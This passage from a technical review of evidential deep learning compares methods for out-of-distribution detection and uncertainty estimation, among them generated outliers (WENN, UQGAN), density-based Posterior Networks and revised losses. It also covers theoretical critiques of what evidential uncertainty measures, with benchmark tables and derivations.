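GEN generates outliers only near the data, in the hope that evidence will also be low further out. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*, by Hu, Ou and colleagues, argues that near and distant outliers are equally important. Gao and colleagues present this as the main difference between the two methods.

The Gaussian example shows why distant outliers could matter. If the outliers again have a mean of 4, but a standard deviation of only 0.5, the ideal evidence is 0.0002 at $x = 4$ and about 1.8 billion at $x = 10$, further out on the same side. The evidence rises because the density of these tightly clustered outliers falls faster than that of the training data. Evidence can therefore be high beyond a thin layer of outliers.

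Hu and colleagues' method, WENN, produces both distant and near outliers with one generator. It uses a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The difference between the average scores of real and generated images estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. This distance shrinks as the generated images improve. The classifier trains on these images throughout, so it receives distant outliers first and nearer ones later. Training stops when the distance levels off, before the classifier can forget the distant outliers.

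The classifier's loss combines the squared-error loss of 2018 with a reward for vacuity on generated images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{in}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{squared}}\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{P_G}\Big[\frac{K}{S}\Big]$$

The generator's objective includes the same reward, which steers it towards images with little evidence. The reward has the least effect where the network is most overconfident, whereas the penalty that Lee and colleagues chose has the most effect there. With ten classes, removing one unit of evidence raises the vacuity by about 0.03 when the strength is 20 but by only 0.00001 when it is 1,000.

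WENN drops the 2018 penalty on misleading evidence, which had suppressed evidence for any second class. An ambiguous image can therefore keep evidence for several classes, with low vacuity and high dissonance. On three overlapping Gaussian clusters, Hu and colleagues found low vacuity throughout the data, high vacuity outside it, and high dissonance along the class boundaries, although the loss has no dissonance term. On five CIFAR-10 classes, WENN gave even misclassified images very low vacuity, whereas GEN and the 2018 network gave them about the same high entropy as unknown images.

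The table shows the AUROC of networks that Hu and colleagues trained themselves. The 2018 network and GEN used entropy as the score.

| ID data | OOD test | Softmax | Evidential network of 2018 | GEN | Lee and colleagues | Outlier exposure | WENN, entropy | WENN, vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.854 | 0.805 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
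| CIFAR-10 | LSUN classrooms | 0.888 | 0.644 | 0.980 | 0.997 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.952 | 0.529 | 0.502 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, GEN did much better than the 2018 network on all three sources, which supports the use of generated outliers. But GEN did worse than a plain softmax classifier on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. With SVHN as ID data, both evidential baselines were close to guessing, which may mean their training failed.

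WENN's reported results are so good that they need independent confirmation. WENN had no real outliers to learn from, and CIFAR-100 contains buses and pickup trucks, which are easily confused with CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles. Hu and colleagues also chose WENN's settings partly by OOD detection performance, while the baselines ran with their default settings. In the attack test, WENN's accuracy fell to chance as soon as the perturbation grew, and its uncertainty rose to the maximum. High uncertainty is better than a confident mistake, but a network this sensitive might also reject slightly noisy photographs of known classes.

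The experiments also do not establish that distant outliers are necessary. Hu and colleagues cite ACET's weaker results as proof that outliers close to the data have a limited effect, but ACET's outliers are altered noise images, which are far from any photograph. A fairer test would compare the same network trained on near outliers, on distant outliers, and on both.

### A set of outliers for each class

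*UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) kept GEN's two-way classifiers but restored the counterexamples that GEN's loss leaves out. Each classifier learns to separate its class from real images of the other classes and from generated images. A conditional GAN, which takes the class label as an additional input, generates separate outliers for each class. Like GEN's generator, it works on the codes of an autoencoder. An outlier for one class may be a normal member of another, so it is used as a counterexample only for the class it was made for. When the codes have few dimensions, an extra loss term spreads the outliers in different directions around each training code to cover the class more evenly.

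UQGAN does not output a Dirichlet, but it also separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity. Let $c_k$ be the sigmoid output for class $k$ out of $n$ equally common classes. In training, each class carries the same weight as everything outside it, although only one ID image in $n$ belongs to it. The method corrects for this and then computes class probabilities and a score for unfamiliarity:

$$\tilde c_k = \frac{c_k}{c_k + (n-1)(1 - c_k)}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\tilde c_k}{\sum_j \tilde c_j}, \qquad u = 1 - \sum_k p_k\, \tilde c_k$$

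Suppose a network with five classes outputs 0.99 for two classes and 0.01 for the other three. The two likely classes each get a probability of about one half, so the entropy is 0.72, but $u$ is only 0.04. The input is ambiguous but familiar. If all five outputs are 0.01, the entropy is 1.61 and $u$ is 0.997.

Oberdiek and colleagues reimplemented GEN and the method of Lee and colleagues, using the same classifier designs as for their own method. They trained on half of the classes in each dataset and tested OOD detection on the remaining classes pooled with several other datasets. The "oracle" column shows the better result from two networks trained on real outliers from the test sources, which serves as an upper bound. All values are AUROC.

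| ID data | Softmax, entropy | Lee and colleagues | GEN | Two-way outputs, no outliers | UQGAN | UQGAN with dropout | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 classes | 0.971 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.896 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes | 0.694 | 0.687 | 0.774 | 0.630 | 0.801 | 0.808 | 0.929 |
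| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | 0.624 | 0.600 | 0.847 | 0.552 | 0.793 | 0.950 | 0.958 |

Comparing UQGAN with the same two-way outputs without generated outliers gives the clearest evidence in this group of papers that generated outliers help. Adding the outliers raised AUROC by 0.14 on CIFAR-10, 0.17 on CIFAR-100 and 0.24 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose from 82.8% to 87.3%, so part of the gain may come from a better classifier. For photographs, adding noise to the codes of real images worked much better than Lee and colleagues' boundary generator. The boundary generator did slightly better than softmax on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

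Generating separate outliers for each class made less difference. UQGAN and GEN were almost equal on CIFAR-10, and GEN was ahead on TinyImageNet unless UQGAN also used Monte Carlo dropout. GEN's lead of 0.054 on TinyImageNet is about as large as the spread that Oberdiek and colleagues report for its result.

The pooled test is a weak measure of performance on the hardest cases. For CIFAR-10, the five unknown CIFAR-10 classes supply 5,000 test images, while house numbers, handwritten digits and clothing supply about 46,000. A method could score well by rejecting digits and clothing even if it accepted unknown animals. On CIFAR-100, GEN and UQGAN without dropout also gave less reliable probabilities than softmax. Their average gaps between confidence and accuracy were 41 and 34 percentage points, compared with 19 for softmax. With dropout, UQGAN's gap fell to 11.

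### Uncertainty and mistakes on familiar digits

If vacuity measures unfamiliarity, it should not simply follow how often the network confuses each class with others. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues tested this on MNIST in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023). They trained 90 small networks with the 2018 method and compared each digit's uncertainty with its recall, the share of its images the network classifies correctly. They then did the same for GEN and for Prior Networks, which used handwritten letters as outliers. Two of the researchers, Cerutti and Kaplan, had also worked on GEN.

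| Method | Correlation of uncertainty with recall | Accuracy of guessing the digit from the strength alone |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network of 2018 | −0.998 | 0.379 |
| GEN | −0.490 | 0.147 |
| Prior Network | −0.403 | 0.152 |

The paper uses "Dirichlet strength" and "uncertainty" interchangeably for the quantity in the middle column, but the negative sign makes sense only for uncertainty, because digits with more mistakes get less evidence. In the 2018 method, the relation is almost perfectly linear. Digits differ so much in strength that a simple classifier could guess the digit from strength alone with an accuracy of 0.379, compared with about 0.1 by chance. For film reviews, strength alone predicted whether a review was positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.94, the same as the full network's.

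Davies and colleagues blame the 2018 penalty, which removes evidence wherever classes overlap, and credit the training outliers for the weaker relation in the other two methods. This explanation is plausible, but the methods differ in more than their outliers. GEN keeps a version of the penalty, and its uncertainty still partly follows ordinary mistakes, with a correlation of −0.490. Training a network with GEN's loss but no generated images would separate the effect of the loss from that of the outliers. Davies and colleagues left GEN out of the tests on text because its generator, which adds noise to image codes, is not easy to adapt to words.

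### Security applications and a scoring error

Research combining evidential outputs with GANs has since moved towards security. *Preliminary Investigation into Uncertainty-Aware Attack Stage Classification* (2025) applies GEN's scheme to recognising which stage a cyberattack has reached. A GAN perturbs the training data to make outliers, and the network should output almost no evidence for them.

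*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) combines a GAN and an evidential network to detect adversarial images. The GAN's discriminator learns to classify images as clean or as one of five types of attack. Another module makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and computes five measures of how much a classifier's predictions and internal features change. An evidential network turns these five measures into evidence for the six categories.

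On TinyImageNet, AEGIS separated clean from attacked images with an average AUROC of 0.918. The score was highest for the fast gradient sign method, at 0.961, and lowest for geometric changes such as rotation, at 0.883. In a preliminary test on larger ImageNet images, the AUROC was 0.897. Boughdiri and colleagues state that the evidential network trained only on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with its six output categories. Either way, the GAN does not supply the network with training outliers, so these results are not evidence for GEN's approach.

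Vacuity has become a common score for evidential language models, but it can mislead when the number of classes differs between inputs. In *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning*, McNamara (2026) examined published code for models that answer multiple-choice questions. The code scored familiar questions with four classes but unfamiliar ones with five, even when these also had four options. Since vacuity is $K/S$, the extra class raised the scores of the unfamiliar questions. With four classes for both, the AUROC for one pair of datasets fell from 0.855 to 0.546. WENN's image tests avoid this problem because one network with a fixed set of classes scores every input. But vacuity values from networks with different numbers of classes, such as the five-class and ten-class networks in these experiments, are not directly comparable.

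## 2020 to 2026: evidential networks that need no outliers

GEN and WENN use artificial outliers to learn where evidence should be low, so their evidence can be far too high in regions those outliers don't cover. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) argue that no explicit set of examples can represent the infinitely many inputs outside the training data. Their network instead estimates the density of the training data around each input and assigns more evidence where the density is higher. Inputs far from the training data therefore get little evidence, without any training on outliers.

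### Pseudo-counts from a density model

A Posterior Network computes its Dirichlet parameters in three steps:

1. An encoder network turns the input $x$ into a short code $v$.
2. A separate density model for each class $k$ gives the density $P_k(v)$ of that class at the code.
3. The network multiplies this density by the number of training examples in the class, $N_k$, and adds a prior count of 1.

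$$e_k = N_k\, P_k(v), \qquad \alpha_k = e_k + 1$$

The density models are normalising flows, which transform a Gaussian through a series of reversible steps. A flow corrects the density for how much each step stretches or squeezes the space, so the total probability stays at one. The evidence for a class therefore adds up to $N_k$ over the whole space of codes, so high evidence in one region has to be balanced by low evidence elsewhere. Prior Networks and the 2018 evidential network do not limit the total evidence in this way.

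Suppose a class has 5,000 training images and its codes are single numbers that follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evidence is about 1,995 at the centre and 0.67 at both 4 and −4. In the earlier density-ratio example, where the outliers were all on one side, the evidence at −4 was 26 billion. Doubling the training set doubles the evidence here but leaves a density ratio unchanged.

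However, the limit applies to the space of codes, not the space of images. Density also depends on the scale of the codes, so the evidence is not literally a count of similar training images. If an encoder shrank codes of six numbers tenfold in every dimension, the densities would rise a millionfold without any new data.

The encoder and the flows train together. The loss is the expected cross-entropy, which raises the evidence for the correct class, minus a very small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy, which favours spread-out distributions. On a dataset of 49 measurements per example, with two of its 11 classes held out as outliers, the full method scored 88.7% on detection, compared with 71.8% when the flows were fitted to an encoder that had already finished training.

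A follow-up from the same group, *Natural Posterior Network* (2021), fits a single density to the codes of all classes. This density sets the amount of evidence, and a separate output determines what the evidence supports. The change extends the method to any target distribution in the exponential family, including the Gaussian for real values and the Poisson for counts.

### Posterior Networks against trained outliers

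Most papers on these methods measure detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), with ID inputs as the positives. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the share of test inputs that are ID, and random guessing gives an AUPR equal to that share. With the full test sets, the share is 28% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 50% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

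On MNIST, Charpentier and colleagues compared their method with reverse-KL Prior Networks of the same basic design. The Prior Networks used either uniform noise or Fashion-MNIST clothing as training outliers. The table gives AUPR in percent, with the Dirichlet strength as the score. The unscaled images have pixel values from 0 to 255, whereas the networks trained on values from 0 to 1.

| OOD test | Prior Network, noise outliers | Prior Network, clothing outliers | Posterior Network |
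|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese characters | 53.8 | 78.1 | 94.6 |
| Clothing | 72.2 | 100.0 (seen) | 97.2 |
| Japanese characters, unscaled | 8.9 | 9.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing, unscaled | 9.0 | 87.5 | 100.0 |

Training on clothing gave the best results for detecting clothing and worse results for everything else, much as training on house numbers had in Lee and colleagues' tests. The results on unscaled images are consistent with Hein and colleagues' theorem that confidence usually grows as an input moves outwards. In a Posterior Network, the code usually moves outwards too, to where the density is close to zero.

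On CIFAR-10, using the VGG-16 image network, the Posterior Network had an AUPR of 77.7% for detecting SVHN images, compared with 49.4% for a Prior Network that used noise as outliers. But this Prior Network classified only 64.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Malinin and Gales reached 92.5% with reverse KL and CIFAR-100 photographs as outliers. The results therefore don't show how the Posterior Network would compare with a well-trained Prior Network.

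Charpentier and colleagues tried four encoders on this test, and with each one the largest mean probability detected house numbers better than the density-based Dirichlet strength did. For VGG-16, the figures were 80.2% and 77.7%.

In a later comparison, evidential networks with density models did almost no better than the simplest evidential method. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024) retrained the main baselines on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16 and tested them on six OOD datasets in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*. The average AUPR was 82.5% for the Posterior Network, 82.4% for the Natural Posterior Network and 82.3% for the 2018 evidential network, which has no density model.

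### Density added at prediction time

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, keep the 2018 loss and use the density only after training. Their network, DAEDL, is trained with $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, as Prior Networks are, without adding the prior count of 1. They then fit one Gaussian per class to the features of the training images, which requires only means and covariances.

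For a new input, DAEDL takes the logarithm of the combined density and rescales it to a number $s$. The least typical training image has $s = 0$, the most typical has $s = 1$, and values outside this range move to the nearer end. The network multiplies every class score by $s$:

$$\alpha_k = \exp(s\, z_k)$$

With scores of 4, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and horse, a typical input has a strength of 58.3 and a probability of 0.94 for dog. At $s = 0.5$ the strength falls to 10.0 and the probability to 0.74, and at $s = 0$ the Dirichlet is flat. If all the scores are negative, however, a smaller $s$ raises the strength, so lower density can increase the evidence.

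DAEDL also uses spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. This keeps small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features. An ablation by Yoon and Kim suggests that spectral normalisation alone provides much of the improvement that the density provides. Adding the density raised the AUPR against SVHN from about 80% to 85% without spectral normalisation, but only from 84.5% to 85.5% with it, a gain within the variation between runs.

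Yoon and Kim prove, under certain assumptions, that DAEDL's uncertainty rises with the average distance to the training data. But average distance can be a poor guide to whether an input is unfamiliar. If the training data form two tight clusters at −5 and 5, a point at 0 is slightly closer to the data on average than a point at the centre of either cluster, even though there are no data near 0. For distances between images, the proof also requires an encoder with residual blocks, which add each block's input to its output, but the CIFAR-10 experiments used VGG-16, which has no residual blocks.

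### What the features leave out

A density model in feature space can only detect differences that the features preserve. Suppose two classes differ in the first of two measurements, and the second lies between −1 and 1 throughout the training data. An encoder can classify perfectly by keeping the first measurement and discarding the second. An input with a typical first measurement and a second of 1,000 then has typical features. Even a perfectly accurate density model cannot assign it low evidence, because the encoder has discarded the measurement that makes it unusual.

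The classification loss encourages an encoder to discard whatever doesn't help separate the training classes. If the encoder keeps only what separates dogs from cats and horses, it may give a fox the same features as an ordinary dog. Spectral normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it limits how far apart the features of similar images can be, but not how close together those of different images can be.

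Estimating the density of the pixels would discard no information, but Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier findings that models of pixel density cannot tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. Longer codes keep more information but make the density harder to estimate, and Posterior Networks did worse when the codes were too long. A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have better features for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The most accurate of the four encoders classified 87.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 84.8% for VGG-16, but its AUPR against SVHN was lower than VGG-16's, at 72.3%.

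Yoon and Kim acknowledge that feature density may fail to capture uncertainty in complex settings. Training outliers can help here because, unlike a density model, they can train the encoder to keep information that the known classes alone do not require. This works only if the outliers differ from the training data in the relevant respect.

### Which parts of the evidential loss matter

Other researchers left density aside and repaired the 2018 loss. Chen and colleagues ask which of its settings follow from subjective logic and which are merely customary. Their version, Re-EDL, makes three changes:

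- It replaces the prior count of 1 per class with an adjustable number $\lambda$, so that $\alpha_k = e_k + \lambda$. Validation data led to 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST.
- It drops the variance term, and the loss becomes the squared error between the label and the Dirichlet's mean.
- It drops the penalty on misleading evidence.

The remaining network is a classifier with a different final step. A smooth version of ReLU (softplus) turns the scores into evidence, and the network adds $\lambda$ and divides by the total. Chen and colleagues consider this the essential step, because replacing softmax with it in ordinary losses improved detection by more than four percentage points. With this step, as in the 2018 network, fitting the labels also affects the total evidence.

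Chen and colleagues attribute overconfidence to the variance term, because it keeps pushing the network to add evidence for the correct class. But the remaining squared error does this too, since the mean reaches 1 only with infinite evidence. The penalty has a much larger effect on the amount of evidence, as the averages for CIFAR-10 show.

| Method | Evidence for the correct class | Evidence for wrong classes | Evidence on OOD images | Average AUPR (%) |
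|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 loss | 283 | 1.7 | 29 | 82.3 |
| 2018 loss without the penalty | 1,123 | 49 | 471 | 84.5 |
| Re-EDL with the penalty | 70 | 0.6 | 10 | 83.7 |
| Re-EDL | 830 | 32 | 302 | 85.5 |

Removing the penalty improved the ranking of inputs but made the vacuity misleading. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.8$, evidence of 302 gives a vacuity of only 0.03. Re-EDL therefore gives a typical unfamiliar image a low vacuity, only slightly higher than that of a familiar one, and users have to choose the threshold accordingly.

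The 2018 tests left open whether the strength adds anything to the mean, and these experiments help to settle that question. With the 2018 loss, vacuity and the largest mean probability had the same AUPR against SVHN, 82.3%. With Re-EDL, vacuity reached 89.9% and the largest mean probability 87.8%. This supports the argument that the penalty destroys information in the total evidence.

Re-EDL's average of 85.5% was also higher than the 84.5% of an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Most of its improvement over the 2018 loss came from house numbers and traffic signs, where the AUPR rose by about 8 and 6 points, compared with less than one point on photographs of food and of faces. However, a version that kept the penalty was more accurate on images with added noise and better at detecting the noise.

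### Training images that yield no evidence

An evidential network is supposed to output no evidence for an unfamiliar input, but every input is unfamiliar at the start of training. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, show that the network may then be unable to learn from it. By the chain rule, the gradient for a class score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_k} \cdot \frac{\partial e_k}{\partial z_k}$$

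With a ReLU, the second factor is zero for any negative score. If all the scores are negative, the image has no evidence and no gradient, whatever its label. Softplus and the exponential always give some evidence, but their gradients vanish as the evidence approaches zero. The penalty on misleading evidence cannot help images with little or no evidence, because it only removes evidence for wrong classes. It may also push more images toward zero evidence.

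Pandey and colleagues trained a small network on four MNIST digits. A softmax version soon classified all four correctly. The evidential version, which used a ReLU, lost all evidence for two of them within a few training steps and stayed at 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with the 2018 squared-error loss and a ReLU reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 points below a softmax network.

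Their remedy adds a term for the correct class $y$ whenever its score is negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cor}} = -\frac{K}{S}\, z_y$$

Training treats the vacuity $K/S$ as a fixed weight, so the gradient is −1 when there is no evidence and moves toward 0 as evidence accumulates. With plenty of labelled data, the output function matters more than the new term. On the full CIFAR-100 training set, with a logarithmic loss, accuracy was 55.5% for a ReLU, 75.8% for an exponential, and 76.0% for an exponential with the new term. An earlier version of the remedy hardly improved detection in Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, where its average AUPR was 82.6%.

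The benefit is much larger when labels are scarce. Pandey and colleagues adapted a pretrained image network to CIFAR-100 with five labelled images per class. With a moderate penalty on misleading evidence, the new term raised accuracy from about 49% to between 74% and 77%, depending on the output function. In the same setting, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.633 to 0.882.

This is a large improvement, but the only baseline was the same model without the new term, and that model misclassified half of the familiar images. The score was one minus the largest class probability, so the result doesn't test vacuity, and a softmax classifier with the same accuracy might do as well. The remedy also leaves the probabilities unreliable. On the full CIFAR-100 data, at the same penalty strength, the network was so underconfident that its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 26 percentage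 points.

### More than one Dirichlet

A Dirichlet with parameters above 1 has a single peak, so it cannot represent a digit as "either clearly a 7 or clearly a 9". Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace it with the flexible Dirichlet, a mixture of $K$ Dirichlets:

$$p(\pi \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\, \alpha + \tau \delta_k)$$

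Here $\delta_k$ is 1 for class $k$ and 0 for the others. Component $k$ adds $\tau$ units of evidence to class $k$ and has weight $p_k$ in the mixture. The network outputs $\alpha$, $\tau$ and the weights in one pass. Its loss is the expected squared error plus the squared error between the weights and the label.

The uncertainty score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. Suppose ten parameters are all 1 and $\tau$ is 20. If two classes share the weight equally, the score is 0.24, about ten times that of a single Dirichlet with the same mean and total strength. If all ten classes share it equally, the score is 0.42. So the method can give an unfamiliar input a higher score than an ambiguous one. But it gives ambiguous inputs the many-peaked shape that reverse KL was meant to remove, as if more data would settle which class they belong to.

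Yoon and Kim tested the method on MNIST with added ambiguous digits, using images of clothing as outliers. The AUPR was 99.8%, against 92.2% for the 2018 network. Fixing $\tau$ and the weights so that the mixture reduces to an ordinary Dirichlet still gave 97.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from other changes, including spectral normalisation and the removal of the old penalty. On CIFAR-10, the method's average uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images, while the 2018 network and DAEDL showed no consistent trend.

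Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, also use a mixture, but with several complete evidential outputs on top of shared features. The first of their three versions, GEM-Core, has one evidential output and scales its evidence by a feature density. It also learns an "energy", meant to be high for unusual features, which controls a gate on each class probability. GEM-Mix adds more evidential outputs and a small network that weights them for each input. GEM-FI adds a penalty on outputs that are very sensitive to small changes in their scores, and trains on outliers generated in feature space.

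The gate has less effect than its description suggests. The network multiplies the class probabilities by the gate and then rescales them to sum to one, so a gate that halves every probability changes nothing. The gate also does not change the Dirichlet strength, which only the density scales down.

The next table gives the AUPR, in percent, of networks trained on CIFAR-10, with strength, vacuity or variance as the score. The second row comes from Chen and colleagues' own training runs.

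| Method | Training outliers | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 evidential network, as usually cited | none | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 2018 evidential network, retrained | none | 82.3 | 87.1 |
| DAEDL | none | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| Re-EDL | none | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| Flexible Dirichlet | none | 91.2 | 88.4 |
| GEM-Core | none | 87.8 | 84.0 |
| GEM-Mix | none | 90.6 | 84.5 |
| GEM-FI | generated | 92.6 | 90.2 |

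Retraining the 2018 network gained about three points on each test, so small differences between papers mean little. On house numbers, the newer methods are clearly better. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, the best method without outliers is only about one point ahead of the retrained 2018 network.

GEM-FI is the only method in the table with an AUPR above 90% on CIFAR-100, apparently because it trains on generated outliers. With the sensitivity penalty but no outliers, its AUPR was 75.0% on SVHN and 72.0% on CIFAR-100. Adding the energy loss, which includes the generated outliers, raised these to 94.9% and 87.4%. Adding a further term that rewards high entropy on outliers lowered the SVHN score to 92.6% and raised the CIFAR-100 score to 90.2%.

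Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. The text reports an AUPR of 93.9% for GEM-Core against SVHN, but the main table gives it at most 89.9%. The paper also reports a Brier score, the average squared error of the class probabilities, of 0.0127 for GEM-Core. If the squared error is summed over the classes, each misclassified image has an error of at least 0.5, so a network that misclassifies 6.7% of images must score at least 0.033.

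## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over what evidential uncertainty means

Nearly all the experiments so far measure whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones. Evidential networks are also supposed to output a score whose value measures uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. A network can rank inputs perfectly without doing this. If its vacuity is 0.001 on every familiar image and 0.002 on every unfamiliar one, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but both values indicate near-certainty. Since 2022, several papers have argued that the usual training losses do not give the score's value its intended meaning, however good the ranking is.

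### Learning about ignorance from labels

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that labels contain no information about a network's own ignorance, which the spread of a Dirichlet is meant to represent. An ordinary classifier can learn class probabilities because labels are samples from them. To learn a Dirichlet the same way, a network would need samples of whole probability vectors, which cannot exist because each input has only one true set of class probabilities.

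Bengs and colleagues set two minimum requirements for a loss that rewards the right amount of spread. The distribution with the lowest loss should become less uncertain, on average, as observations accumulate, and with unlimited data it should shrink to a single point at the true probabilities. They test these requirements on repeated tosses of one coin, a classification problem with two classes and a single input. Bayes' rule meets both requirements here. Starting from a flat Dirichlet, it gives the parameters (4, 8) after 3 tails and 7 heads, and (301, 701) after 300 tails and 700 heads.

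The expected squared error and the expected cross-entropy do not meet the first requirement when used alone. Both losses are convex, so a spread-out distribution always has a higher expected loss than a single point at its mean. The loss is therefore lowest for a single point at the observed frequency, however few tosses there have been. After one toss that lands heads, the output with the lowest loss is complete certainty that the coin always lands heads.

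Most evidential losses add a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the KL divergence from the flat Dirichlet. The penalty resembles a Bayesian prior, except that it applies to every training example, whereas a prior counts only once and so loses influence as data accumulate.

Two of the three proofs in the 2022 paper contain an error, which Shen, Ryu and colleagues found in 2024. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the negative of the differential entropy. The proofs take the entropy of a single point to be 0, but it is minus infinity. With two classes, the flat distribution has entropy 0, so the proofs in effect give complete certainty the same penalty as complete ignorance. With the correct value, a single point has an infinite penalty, and the theorem that a small $\lambda$ leads to complete certainty no longer holds. The paper's conclusion about the losses still holds, because for every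 positive $\lambda$ the best distribution keeps some spread even with unlimited data, which violates the second requirement.

The paper's simulation also fits its argument badly. Bengs and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does not fall as the sample grows, but in their own table it does. For a fair coin and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the entropy falls from 7.4 after 10 tosses to 1.6 after 100,000, on a scale from 0 to 9.97. The entropy depends almost entirely on $\lambda$ divided by the number of tosses. When that ratio is 0.0001, the entropy is 4.87 for $\lambda = 0.1$ with 1,000 tosses, 4.94 for $\lambda = 1$ with 10,000, and 4.87 for $\lambda = 10$ with 100,000. One would expect this pattern if the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset, like a Bayesian prior, and not once per toss.

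### No loss on labels can reward honest spread

The 2022 results concern particular losses. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any other loss could work. Suppose a forecaster's honest belief about the class probabilities is the distribution $Q$, but the forecaster may report a different distribution $\hat Q$. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

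$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_Q[\pi_k]\; L(\hat Q, k)$$

The right-hand side depends on $Q$ only through its mean. The Dirichlets (5, …, 5) and (1, …, 1) have the same mean, so the best report for someone who knows that the classes are about equally likely is also the best for someone who knows nothing. Therefore, no loss that compares a report with a label can make the honest report the only best choice for both people.

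Bengs and colleagues go further in their theorem, claiming that for two broad types of loss, an honest report does not always minimise the loss. The January 2023 text seems to overstate this. With two classes, the squared error between the label and the mean of $\hat Q$ meets the conditions for the first type, and an honest report does minimise it, as does every other report with the same mean. The practical conclusion still holds, since a network cannot learn the right spread from a loss that ignores spread. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which then influences the answer.

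The argument applies only to losses computed from labels. If a designer can construct a suitable target distribution in another way, a network can learn the spread of that distribution by minimising a KL divergence.

### A reference for the right amount of spread

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) offers one candidate for such a target. If we drew many training sets of the same size from the same source and trained an ordinary classifier on each, the spread of their predictions for one input would show how much the answer depends on which data happened to be available. For a fair coin, the estimated probability of heads has a standard deviation of 0.05 across sets of 100 tosses and 0.005 across sets of 10,000.

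Jürgens and colleagues compare this reference distribution with what evidential losses produce. Without a penalty, the best output for a classifier is again a single point. With a penalty, there is always some penalty weight $\lambda$ for which the best output differs from the reference. They conclude that evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute. Such a measure may still rank inputs correctly, but its value does not give the amount of uncertainty.

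### The best output in closed form

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, calculate exactly which outputs minimize many of these losses. They first prove that several losses with different motivations are equivalent on ID data. These include the losses of the reverse-KL Prior Network, the Posterior Network, the Natural Posterior Network and belief matching, a method that trains a Dirichlet by variational inference without outliers.

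Take one input with true class probabilities $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, and let $q$ be the distribution that the network outputs for it. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss is

$$\sum_{k} \eta_k\, \mathbb{E}_q[-\ln \pi_k] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1)\big)$$

The flat Dirichlet has a constant density, so the KL divergence equals $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(\pi)]$ plus a constant. Taking $\lambda$ outside gives

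$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\ln q(\pi) - \sum_{k} \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda} \ln \pi_k\Big] + \text{constant}$$

Apart from a constant, the sum inside the brackets is the log density of a Dirichlet with parameters $1 + \eta_k/\lambda$. The loss is therefore $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from $q$ to that Dirichlet, plus a constant, and it is lowest when the two are equal:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{\eta_k}{\lambda}, \qquad S = K + \frac{1}{\lambda}, \qquad \frac{K}{S} = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}$$

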